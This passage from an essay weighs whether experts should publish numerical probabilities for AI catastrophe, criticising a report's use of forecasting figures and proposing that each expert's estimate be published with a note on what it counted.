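One argument for publishing a number is that risk managers commonly rank dangers by multiplying their probability by the harm they would do, so a danger with no estimated probability may drop off the list. People who avoid numbers still have to decide how much to spend on a danger, so they rely on a rough estimate that nobody else can see or criticise. Publishing numbers also reveals disagreements that stay hidden when people describe risks in words.

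The argument against asking for such judgements is that people soon forget how weakly supported the numbers are. In 2023 two forecasters objected that the XPT's long-range figures read more like an opinion poll than like forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that forecasters in the XPT put extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent, without mentioning that this was the experts' figure and that the superforecasters' was about a seventh as high. Although it describes its own panel's averages as a summary of belief, not calibrated frequencies, it argues that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. The frameworks it cites are American guidelines for dams and similar structures, which engineers can inspect and compare with the failure record of others like them.

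A false number could also do more harm than no number. The British officials who gave no likelihood for chronic risks at least left readers aware that the likelihood was unknown. A published estimate of 2 per cent for gradual disempowerment might end the discussion, even if wording the question differently would have produced 4 per cent, as the AI Impacts surveys suggest it could.

On balance, asking experts for a number seems worthwhile, as long as their answers aren't reduced to a single average. Suppose ten experts give answers from 0.1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 5. The median alone would be nearly useless. Publishing all ten answers, with a sentence from each expert on what they had counted, would help much more. Readers might then find that the expert at 60 per cent had counted futures in which pensioners live comfortably but their votes no longer matter, while the expert at 0.1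 had counted only futures in which machines rule over people.
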